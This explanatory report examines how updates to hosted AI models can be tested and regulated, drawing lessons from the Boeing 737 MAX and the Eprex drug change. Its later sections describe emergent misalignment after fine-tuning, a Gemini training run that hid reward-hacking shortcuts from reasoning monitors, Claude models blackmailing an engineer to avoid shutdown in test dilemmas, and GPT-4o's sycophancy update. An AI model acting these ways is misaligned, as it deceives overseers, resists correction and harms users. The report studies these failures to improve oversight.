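A provider cannot test an update against every way its customers use the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) therefore proposes that the business using a model should decide whether to accept an update. The business writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for its application. It then groups its tests by the risk they address and runs each test several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with the contract. If any group fails, the business reviews the update before adopting it, and may rewrite its prompts or switch to a fallback.

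One proposed example is an assistant that writes code. Its database code must pass more than 95% of the tests, all of its structured output must be in the right format, and none of its code may violate the security rules. Scoring each group of tests separately matters because better database code could hide a security failure in a single average.

Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. Code for databases and authentication stayed fairly stable from model to model, but tasks that required a strict data format often broke. One model returned JavaScript when the task called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Most of these comparisons were between models with different names, so a customer would already know the model had changed. The best evidence of a silent update was a database function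 that passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure, but identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, so a single failure could easily have been chance.

The same randomness makes the pass marks difficult to set. If an assistant formats its output correctly 99.5% of the time, a gate that requires a perfect score on 200 outputs would reject it about 63% of the time (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), even if the provider had changed nothing. A small test, on the other hand, can miss problems. If the business found no security violations in 40 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that they cannot tell whether a set of prompts covers the behaviour that matters.

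A gate can catch harm that a general benchmark would miss. Suppose a factory uses the office assistant to answer questions about cleaning chemicals, and its contract requires a warning whenever two products are dangerous to mix. The prompt edit would probably fail a test of that requirement, although it might not affect any of the provider's own measurements. But the gate only blocks the update if the factory, like the hospital with a change plan, can stay on the old version while it runs the test. Because the provider controls the system prompt, the factory's staff would already be using the new version when it was tested. The factory could switch off the assistant or use another if the test failed, but to catch the problem it would have to test regularly, not just when the provider announced a change.

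### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case ties its claims to evidence, so it can also show which evidence an update has made out of date. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) builds on this by proposing software that connects each claim to measurements of the system and flags the claim for review when a measurement no longer supports it. The method comes from self-driving cars, whose makers also have to maintain a safety argument while the product and its surroundings change. The paper demonstrates it on an argument about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

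In the case for the office assistant, the company might claim that the system refuses to help with cyberattacks, based on a test of particular weights running under a particular system prompt. Both updates would change part of what was tested, so the company would have to repeat the test or explain why the old result still applied. It could leave unchanged any claim that did not depend on the model's answers, such as the claim that only authorised staff can copy the weights. This is close to the EU Code's approach, in which a full reassessment depends on whether the justification for accepting a model's risks still holds.

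The approach avoids having to choose one threshold for every kind of change, but it relies on the company to record what each claim depends on. If the company did not realise that its claim about dangerous advice depended on the wording of the system prompt, the software would not flag a change to it. The software is just as likely to flag too many claims, because almost every claim about a model's answers depends on its weights, and any fine-tune could therefore reopen most of the case. Supporters can point out that a company can rerun automated tests cheaply, and that a long list of reopened claims may accurately reflect how little it knows about the new version. Cârlan and colleagues stress that getting the original argument right is still most important.

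### Which rules would catch the two updates

The table applies each rule to the office assistant. "Depends" means that the answer turns on a measurement or on somebody's judgement.

| Rule | Who must act | One-line prompt edit | Small fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third compute threshold | A company modifying another's model | No | No, even if a customer does it |
| Annual review of safeguards | The company that adopts it | At the next review | At the next review |
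| AI Act, substantial modification | Usually the provider of a high-risk system | Depends on the use, and on the effect on compliance or purpose | Depends on the same things |
| EU Code, lighter evaluation | Companies that sign | Depends on the trigger points they chose | Depends on the trigger points they chose |
| EU Code, full reassessment | Companies that sign | Depends on whether the case for accepting the risks still holds | Depends on the same thing |
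| California's SB 53 | The developer | Probably not | Probably not |
| Capability trigger (proposed) | The provider | Depends on test results | Depends on test results |
| Drift trigger (proposed) | The provider | Depends on test results | Depends on test results |
| Component trigger (proposed) | The provider | Yes | No |
| Compatibility gate (proposed) | The customer | Depends on the customer's tests | Depends on the customer's tests |
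| Revisable safety case (proposed) | The developer | Yes, if the case records the prompt | Yes, if the case records the weights |

A "yes" in the table can have very different consequences. The component trigger would produce an entry in a public log, while a full reassessment under the EU Code could delay the release. No rule now in force is certain to be triggered by either update before customers receive it. The Code comes closest, but the provider itself judges whether its case for accepting the risks still holds.

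The written rules could easily be extended to small fine-tunes by adding the weights to the list of components whose modification a provider must disclose. The resulting log would be long, and most entries would be trivial. Drug companies already report minor manufacturing changes in a similar way, once a year. A year would be too long to wait for a hosted model, but the provider could publish an entry on the day of each change, and officials could use the log to choose which updates to examine more closely.

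## Aircraft and drug changes whose effects were missed

Officials can pick out the important entries in a log of changes only if the descriptions give them some idea of each change's effects. This seems more likely for aircraft and medicines than for AI models, because an engineer can calculate what a heavier engine does to a wing, and a chemist can measure how a new ingredient alters a drug. In two well-documented cases, though, a manufacturer knew what it had altered and still missed a dangerous effect. One is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in less than five months, killing 346 people. The other is Eprex, an anaemia drug whose maker replaced a stabilising ingredient shortly before a rare and severe blood disorder became more common among patients taking it.

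### How the FAA classified the 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit new engines to its 737, after Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient A320. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, cites an analyst's estimate that new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new airplane. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines higher and further forward on the wings. This made the airplane more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could lead to a stall, where the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

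According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the size and position of the new engines led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software designed to keep the airplane's handling consistent with that of earlier 737s. Engineers could therefore work out much of what the new engines would do, but they missed the danger in the software they added to compensate.

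Boeing applied in January 2012 to amend the 737's type certificate, which dated from 1967. That July the FAA found the MAX to be a "significant product level change". It did not consider the change substantial, and in March 2017 it issued an amended certificate rather than a new one. After the crashes, an FAA web page described the design changes as "minor", which was wrong in the terms of the changed product rule. The House committee saw the description as an attempt to play the changes down.

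The classification was not unusual. The *Official Report of the Special Committee*, published in 2020 by a panel that the Secretary of Transportation appointed, lists the Airbus A320 family's version with new engines as a significant change under the existing certificate too. The FAA also commissioned a review by specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for choosing between a new and an amended certificate, but criticised the guidance behind that choice for concentrating on large structural changes and not treating changes in software or in the crew's role as substantial.

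MCAS was hard to spot in the descriptions of the MAX, so anyone who used them to decide what to examine most closely would have had little reason to choose it. The House committee's staff counted 201 "significant changes" in the paper that Boeing submitted to the FAA in June 2012, including 94 to the airplane's systems. That paper mentioned MCAS briefly, as one of several software changes to the flight controls. The special committee's shorter list of 12 significant changes seems to describe the same airplane in less detail. New engines come first, and MCAS falls under the eleventh item, "system revisions".

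### The exception on crew alerting

Because the change was significant, Boeing had to meet the latest standards or justify exceptions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found exceptions to about 40 regulations. The most disputed exception concerned how the airplane alerts its pilots. Most newly certificated airliners since 1982 have had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 still relied on an older arrangement of separate warnings and lights. The latest standard's requirements included alerts that reach pilots through at least two senses and a design that prevents unnecessary alerts.

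In an internal presentation in June 2012, Boeing staff acknowledged that the 737's alerting would not comply with the latest alerting standard. They planned to argue that compliance was impractical because the cost was out of proportion to the safety gain. They also warned that complying would cause delays and require extra training for pilots who already flew older 737s. The presentation asked finance staff for help with "how to structure our cost story". The FAA noted in 2014 that it might disagree with some of Boeing's reasons for seeking exceptions, but it eventually accepted this exception. The MAX met some paragraphs of the standard and not others, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that it took considerable background knowledge to work out which.

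Boeing and the FAA settled the certification basis in February 2014, almost two years before Boeing began flight tests. During those tests, Boeing extended MCAS to new conditions. The two sides had therefore weighed the value of better alerts before they knew every situation in which pilots might need them. The House committee reported that some experts believe a modern alerting system could have reduced the confusion in both cockpits. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that such a system would have prevented either crash.

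### How MCAS gained authority

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, in which the MAX might not have met the FAA's handling requirements without help. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which pushed the nose down and made the pilot pull harder on the control column. In flight tests, Boeing then found that the airplane also handled unacceptably at low speed when close to a stall, so it extended MCAS to cover those conditions. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that MCAS had evolved "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

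Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension to low speeds. An official who relied on those documents would have assessed the earlier, milder function.

MCAS could also act more than once. The FAA (2020) set out the sequence when it cleared the MAX to fly again:

1. A single faulty sensor reports that the airplane's angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, is too high.
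2. MCAS moves the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. The pilot uses an electric switch to move the stabiliser back, then releases the switch.
4. The release resets MCAS. If the false reading continues, MCAS pushes the nose down again five seconds later.

Each command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated commands could add up unless the pilots fully reversed each one. Eventually the pilots could no longer raise the nose with the elevators, the hinged tail surfaces they move with the control column.

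In its safety calculation, Boeing assumed a much shorter event, in which a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would have moved it 0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees, which a pilot should have been able to correct. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies supporting those figures. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

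A related test, of whether pilots could control the MAX with its stabiliser in the wrong position, had a similar weakness. Boeing assumed the stabiliser would move for three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees in total. MCAS would have moved it 0.81 degrees in that time, about a third more. Both figures cover only one movement, but the crews in both accidents faced several.

### Why nobody assessed MCAS as a whole

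In its submissions to the FAA, Boeing dealt with each change separately and showed that it met particular regulations. Many of the submissions were revised versions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not assessed the safety of MCAS as a whole, from the sensor that triggered it to the pilots who would have to deal with a fault. Boeing had also reused parts of the earlier airplane's assessment without checking well enough that they still applied.

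Boeing had not altered the angle-of-attack sensor, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that none of the changes, including MCAS, affected it. The sensor therefore did not count as an affected area, even though a false reading from it could now move the stabiliser. Members of the review recommended that regulators also examine "areas affecting a change". The existing rule was arguably wide enough already, because the consequences of a sensor failure had changed and so called for a new finding of compliance. On either reading, an assessor had to trace the connection from the sensor to the stabiliser, which a list of altered parts would not have shown.

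The assessment may also have understated the probability of a serious MCAS failure. Boeing classed the failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability that MCAS would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the airplane would be in the relevant flight conditions. This allowed MCAS itself to fail as often as once in ten thousand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that using it in this kind of safety calculation was not standard practice.

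MCAS also did not go through a separate check of how it would affect the crew. Boeing did not identify it as subject to the FAA's standard for equipment that pilots use, so nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it. Boeing and the FAA did fly the MAX with MCAS working and with it switched off. Boeing also analysed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and concluded that this would be less serious than a runaway stabiliser, a fault pilots already trained for. According to the special committee, the FAA's rules did not require tests that combined a mechanical failure with a human one.

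### What a different class would not have fixed

These mistakes in analysis do not show that the FAA was wrong to allow an amended type certificate for the MAX. MCAS was new, so Boeing had to show that it complied whether the certificate was new or amended. The special committee asked a wide range of people whether a new certificate would have led to closer scrutiny or a safer airplane, and reported that the experts all said no. It concluded that the FAA had followed its process and had correctly allowed an amended certificate, but it called for better assessment of pilots' performance, how changed parts interact with the rest of the airplane, and the combined effect of many changes.

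The experts' answer deserves some weight, but the special committee had chosen a "collaborative, not investigatory" approach, and many of the people it consulted worked within the system under review. A new certificate would have required Boeing to meet the latest alerting standard across the whole airplane, unless the FAA granted an exemption. It would also have required a fresh assessment of the old sensor, although a team that made the same assumptions about pilots might have approved the sensor again.

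During certification, information about MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual for crews. As a result, the FAA board that assessed pilots' training needs did not fully understand the function. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the Joint Authorities Technical Review had found that Boeing withheld key information from pilots and regulators. The review's own account is more cautious. Its members accepted that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but found that the information had reached separate groups in fragments and sometimes too late to influence the design. They believed that the FAA's technical staff would probably have asked for further analysis if they had known the details, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way.

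Other failures involved delegation. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to make some findings on its behalf. The FAA at first kept 58 of the MAX's 93 certification plans for itself but later delegated more of them, including safety documents on MCAS. The special committee considered this normal, since the FAA had by then spent several years reviewing the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that extensive delegation need not compromise safety, as long as the regulator stays involved and understands what it is delegating. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers for five families of aircraft, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The review also found signs that some of those people faced undue pressure. Putting the change in a higher class would have given both groups more to examine without adding staff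 or making them more independent.

Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the MAX complied with the regulations, and the House committee argued that two crashes of a compliant airplane proved that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The crashes do show that the approved design was unsafe, but it is less clear that the MAX complied with every rule. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, for example, could not determine how Boeing had met the latest standard for the autopilot, and asked the FAA to look again. The evidence therefore suggests that both the rules and their application were weak, but it does not show how much each contributed.

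### A new stabiliser in Eprex

The change to Eprex was much smaller. Eprex is a brand of epoetin alfa, a manufactured form of erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the bone marrow to make red blood cells. Doctors give it to patients with anaemia caused by kidney disease. Until 1998 the product contained albumin, a protein from human blood, to keep the hormone stable. The manufacturer replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80, a detergent-like substance, and the amino acid glycine because of concern that albumin might transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease.

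Some patients then developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and their own erythropoietin. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red cells, a condition called pure red cell aplasia, and they depended on transfusions. Doctors had reported only three cases linked to manufactured erythropoietin in its first years of use, according to *Pure red cell aplasia and anti-erythropoietin antibodies in patients on hemodialysis*. *Trace Levels of Innate Immune Response Modulating Impurities* reports that 206 patients developed the condition between 1999 and 2002. More than 90% of the patients in the wider outbreak had taken Eprex.

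*Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* compiles estimates of how often the condition occurred in patients with chronic kidney disease from 1998 to 2003. A patient-year is one patient treated for one year.

| Product | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|
| Eprex (epoetin alfa) | 0.2–4.5 |
| NeoRecormon (epoetin beta) | 0.14–0.2 |
| Epogen or Procrit (epoetin alfa) | 0.06–0.2 |

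Epogen and Procrit contained the same type of active ingredient as Eprex, so the ingredient's name would not have shown which product was riskier. The figures for Eprex also varied widely, so an average for the whole period could hide how bad the worst years were.

Even the highest rate was too low for an ordinary trial to detect reliably. If the manufacturer had given the new version to 1,000 patients for a year, at 4.5 cases per 10,000 patient-years, it should have expected 0.45 cases and would have had about a 36% chance of seeing at least one (1 − e^−0.45). A 95% chance would have required nearly 6,700 patients. A single case might still have seemed a coincidence, since the condition also has other causes.

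This helps explain why the problem lasted so long. Accounts disagree about when cases peaked. *Pure red cell aplasia and anti-erythropoietin antibodies in patients on hemodialysis* gives 2001, *Protein comparability assessments and potential applicability of high throughput biophysical methods* gives 2002, and *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* gives 2002–2003. Whichever date is right, cases kept rising for about three years or more after the change. Doctors may have recognised the pattern before the peak, but many patients had already received the new version by then.

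Eprex was sold outside the United States, mainly in Europe, and European regulators oversaw the change, so the case is not evidence that the FDA's classes failed. Those classes would probably have required prior approval for the change, but that would have helped only if the company or the reviewers had known which test to ask for.

### Rival explanations for the Eprex cases

One possible cause is the packaging, since the manufacturer sold Eprex in prefilled syringes with uncoated rubber stoppers. Polysorbate 80 may have drawn substances out of the rubber, and these may have stimulated the immune system to attack the hormone. *A critical opinion-based review of hospital pharmacy compounding* also links the immune response to the new stabiliser and the rubber. If this is right, the hazard came from combining the two, and no one could have identified it from the description of either one alone.

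Another possibility is that the hormone became less stable without albumin, particularly if the syringes got warm, and formed clumps called aggregates. The immune system sometimes reacts to aggregated proteins as if they were foreign. *Early Implementation of QbD in Biopharmaceutical Development* calls this one of the most common explanations, but adds that researchers do not know what type or amount of aggregation is dangerous, so a manufacturer could have measured the aggregates accurately without knowing whether they were dangerous.

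The route of injection also mattered, since almost all the patients had injected the drug under the skin rather than receiving it into a vein. But the route cannot be the whole explanation, because the condition later became rare even among kidney patients who injected such drugs under the skin for long periods. Injecting under the skin probably made something else in the product more dangerous.

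In a related case, Sandoz developed HX575, a drug modelled on Eprex, and compared the two in a trial of injections under the skin. The company stopped the trial early after two patients who had received HX575 developed neutralising antibodies. *Evaluation of the safety and immunogenicity of subcutaneous HX575 epoetin alfa* reports that a few syringes from two batches contained unusually high levels of aggregates, possibly because tungsten had come off the pins used to shape the glass. This makes it more plausible that packaging can cause such reactions, but it is not evidence that tungsten caused the Eprex cases.

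Traces of bacterial material could have a similar effect. *Trace Levels of Innate Immune Response Modulating Impurities* describes an experiment in which researchers added tiny amounts of two immune-stimulating substances to human erythropoietin and gave the mixture to mice. Together, the substances caused a clinically relevant fall in the share of the blood made up of red cells. The experiment shows that small impurities can be harmful in combination, but it doesn't show that Eprex contained them. In 2010 the researchers still considered the exact cause of the human cases unresolved.

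Several measures helped to end the rise in cases. *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation* reports that the manufacturer switched to stoppers coated with a fluorine-based resin. Regulators barred injections of Eprex under the skin for patients with kidney disease, though they later allowed them again. Doctors also received new safety guidance. Because these measures came at around the same time, it is difficult to tell which reduced cases the most. The fall in cases is consistent with the leachate explanation but doesn't prove it.

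### What investigators had to work with

Investigators quickly linked the second MAX crash to the first by comparing satellite tracking data with data from the first airplane's flight recorder. Evidence at the second crash site also showed that the airplane had been in a configuration in which MCAS could operate. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. Investigators of the first crash found that an earlier repair had left that airplane's angle-of-attack sensor miscalibrated.

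Every MAX had the same basic design, so engineers could study how MCAS worked and correct it for the whole fleet. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, act only once each time the angle became too high, and leave the pilots enough control to recover. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on its review. Boeing and the FAA could also look for other faults in the design without waiting for another accident. During the review, they found an extremely unlikely computer fault that would have required pilots to respond promptly, and Boeing added a monitor to stop it.

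Drug investigators have similar advantages. Batch records connect a patient's syringe to the materials and equipment that produced it, and a company can keep samples from each batch for later tests. In the HX575 trial, only two cases prompted a search that led to particular syringes and a possible source of contamination. With Eprex, researchers used chemistry and immunology to draw up a short list of possible causes, though they could not settle on one. The manufacturer could coat the stoppers before anyone had proved that the rubber was the cause.

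None of this helped the people harmed before the investigations began, but it let regulators examine the product that caused the harm and check a proposed remedy against it. Investigators can do the same for a hosted AI model only if the provider has kept the old weights, system prompt and other settings. If the provider has overwritten them, investigators may have a record of the harmful answers but be unable to run the system that produced them.

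## Whether an AI update's effects can be foreseen or tested for

Boeing and the maker of Eprex overlooked dangerous effects even though both had well-developed theory. AI developers have little such theory. They choose the training examples and how to score a model's answers, but an automatic process determines how much each weight changes. Experiments have shown that a small adjustment can have widespread effects, and some researchers have begun to forecast those effects from the training data.

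### Narrow training with broad effects

A model is misaligned if it acts against the intentions or interests of the people it is supposed to serve. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues made OpenAI's GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it to do one bad thing. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied it with security flaws that it didn't mention. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including hostile remarks about humans and dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

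The researchers trained one comparison model on secure code and another on the same flawed code, but with examples in which the user asked for the flaws for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned. An official who read "fine-tuned on insecure code" in a log of changes could not have told whether the model would become broadly misaligned, because that depended on what the user had asked for in the training examples.

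*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts a change as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning increases bad behaviour outside the subject of the training data, and the increase is not just due to a loss of ability. Researchers have since produced the effect with incorrect advice, harmful text, and data that was harmless or unrelated to the resulting behaviour. They have also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and is trained to favour those that score well. The rate depends on the data, the model and the training settings, so the original 20% is not a general estimate. Models with the same score on the original eight questions can also misbehave in different ways, which a single threshold on that score would not distinguish.

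Results vary widely between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, concentrated in the DeepSeek and Qwen families above 200 billion weights. Larger models tended to show it more severely (correlation 0.67). In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models tested became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three datasets, which covered bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Some of these models had behaved much better than others before fine-tuning because of their main training data, but this did not meaningfully protect them. The two counts are hard to compare, partly because "consistent" misalignment is a stricter standard than showing the effect at all.

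*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Stopping early may work because it gives up some fit to the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the training schedule and found no strong examples of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. To use early stopping, a developer has to test intermediate versions for misbehaviour as well as skill. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model may have no access to those versions, though training the model more gently removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

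These experiments do not suggest that 10,000 conversations about arranging meetings would make the office assistant hostile. Researchers usually pick data they expect to cause trouble, and most fine-tuning data is more ordinary. But the experiments do show that a small dataset does not by itself make an update safe, since 6,000 examples were enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

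### A penalty on written reasoning

An update that sounds like a safety improvement can also have the wrong effect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

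Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

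Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run in which the scoring no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed about level, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions. The evidence comes from one small run that did not contribute to any production model, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

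Drug companies may add a quality test without waiting for approval. A new laboratory test does not change the tablet, but adding a penalty for cheating to an AI model's training changes the model and may also weaken the evidence that people use to supervise it. An AI regulator that copied the drug rule might still let developers add such a penalty without waiting for approval.

### How far alignment training carries over

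Training a model to behave well often has a narrower effect than developers hoped. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude, Anthropic's model, could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but its rate of misconduct in the test dilemmas fell only from 22% to 15%.

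The misconduct rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the training examples also explained its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The researchers then got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. In the last step of preparing that dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%. A public log that listed "fine-tuned on ethical advice" would have been accurate with or without the rewriting.

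Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on cases like those in a blackmail test did not reduce its misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, had a blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the training examples. The training had improved the test score more than the model's general conduct, so the score had become a less reliable guide to how the model behaved elsewhere.

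Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI, between its main training and its fine-tuning. The choice of documents made no substantial difference to the model's scores on realistic chat and agent tests.

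In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each problem already had a public benchmark, so the agents had a defined target to improve. This suggests that developers can fix a fault they can measure, which is easier than foreseeing how an update will change behaviour they haven't measured.

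The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different statements of intended values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. This would make it hard to write AI guidance like the FDA's tables for changes to tablets. The FDA can adjust its limits for a drug that dissolves poorly, but nobody yet knows which properties of a model would call for a similar adjustment.

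### Forecasting an update from its data

Even a partial forecast could help a developer decide where to look for problems. *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced one method that uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers compare the activations when a model displays a trait, such as flattery, with those when it does not. The difference gives a direction that represents the trait. Before any training, they can then check whether a dataset's examples point further in that direction than the model's own answers would. In tests on two small open models, the shift along these directions during fine-tuning correlated closely (0.76 to 0.97) with how strongly the model later displayed the trait.

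Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. Methods like these require access to the model's internals, which the provider has but a customer or outside auditor usually does not.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to manage without that access. They built a benchmark of more than 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Each asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given misbehaviour, by more than harmless fine-tuning does. The leading AI models did poorly when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast, and some did no better than chance. The researchers' own method has an AI agent inspect the dataset, and a simple statistical formula then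 combines four quantities:

- how strongly the data pushes towards the misbehaviour in question;
- how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind;
- how often that misbehaviour appeared in earlier fine-tuning experiments;
- how often the model already chose the bad answer before fine-tuning.

The researchers tested the formula on datasets they had not used to fit it and on five models more capable than the ones they had used. When they compared a case in which the misbehaviour had increased with one in which it had not, the formula gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. When they made the two kinds of case equally common, it classified 69.7% correctly.

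The formula would be a useful warning system, helping officials decide what to test first, but a poor basis for waiving tests. In the original test set, misbehaviour increased in about 22% of cases. Suppose a regulator used the formula on 1,000 such cases, and it was equally accurate for bad and harmless ones. It would correctly flag about 153 of the 220 bad cases and miss 67. It would also flag 236 of the 780 harmless ones. About 11% of the roughly 611 cases it cleared would still be bad, half the original rate.

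The method has other limits that matter more for real updates. Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in open conversation. When they used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models often did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was not clear in long simulated conversations. They also fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples at a time and did not study reinforcement learning. The method can forecast a misbehaviour only after someone has named it. In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update that combined several changes to reinforcement learning and caused a fault that its release process had no test for.

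### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out the new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it aimed to please people at the expense of honesty or their interests. It not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

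The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal (a score used in reinforcement learning) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Boeing had similarly dealt with the changes to the 737 MAX one by one.

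OpenAI reviewed the combined model before releasing it to everyone:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, with some high-stakes questions such as suicide | OpenAI described no failure |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
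| Expert testing | Hands-on conversations with the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the release process | None |

The expert testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update over a vague unease that its measurements did not support. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The users' approval was weak evidence here, since people may well approve of a model that flatters them.

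By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because that version was still available, OpenAI could end the problem before it had fully explained it.

OpenAI's explanations changed over the following days. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Three days later it described an interaction between several changes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update's system message at launch had unintended effects. These accounts are compatible, but outsiders could not tell how much each factor contributed.

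OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle.

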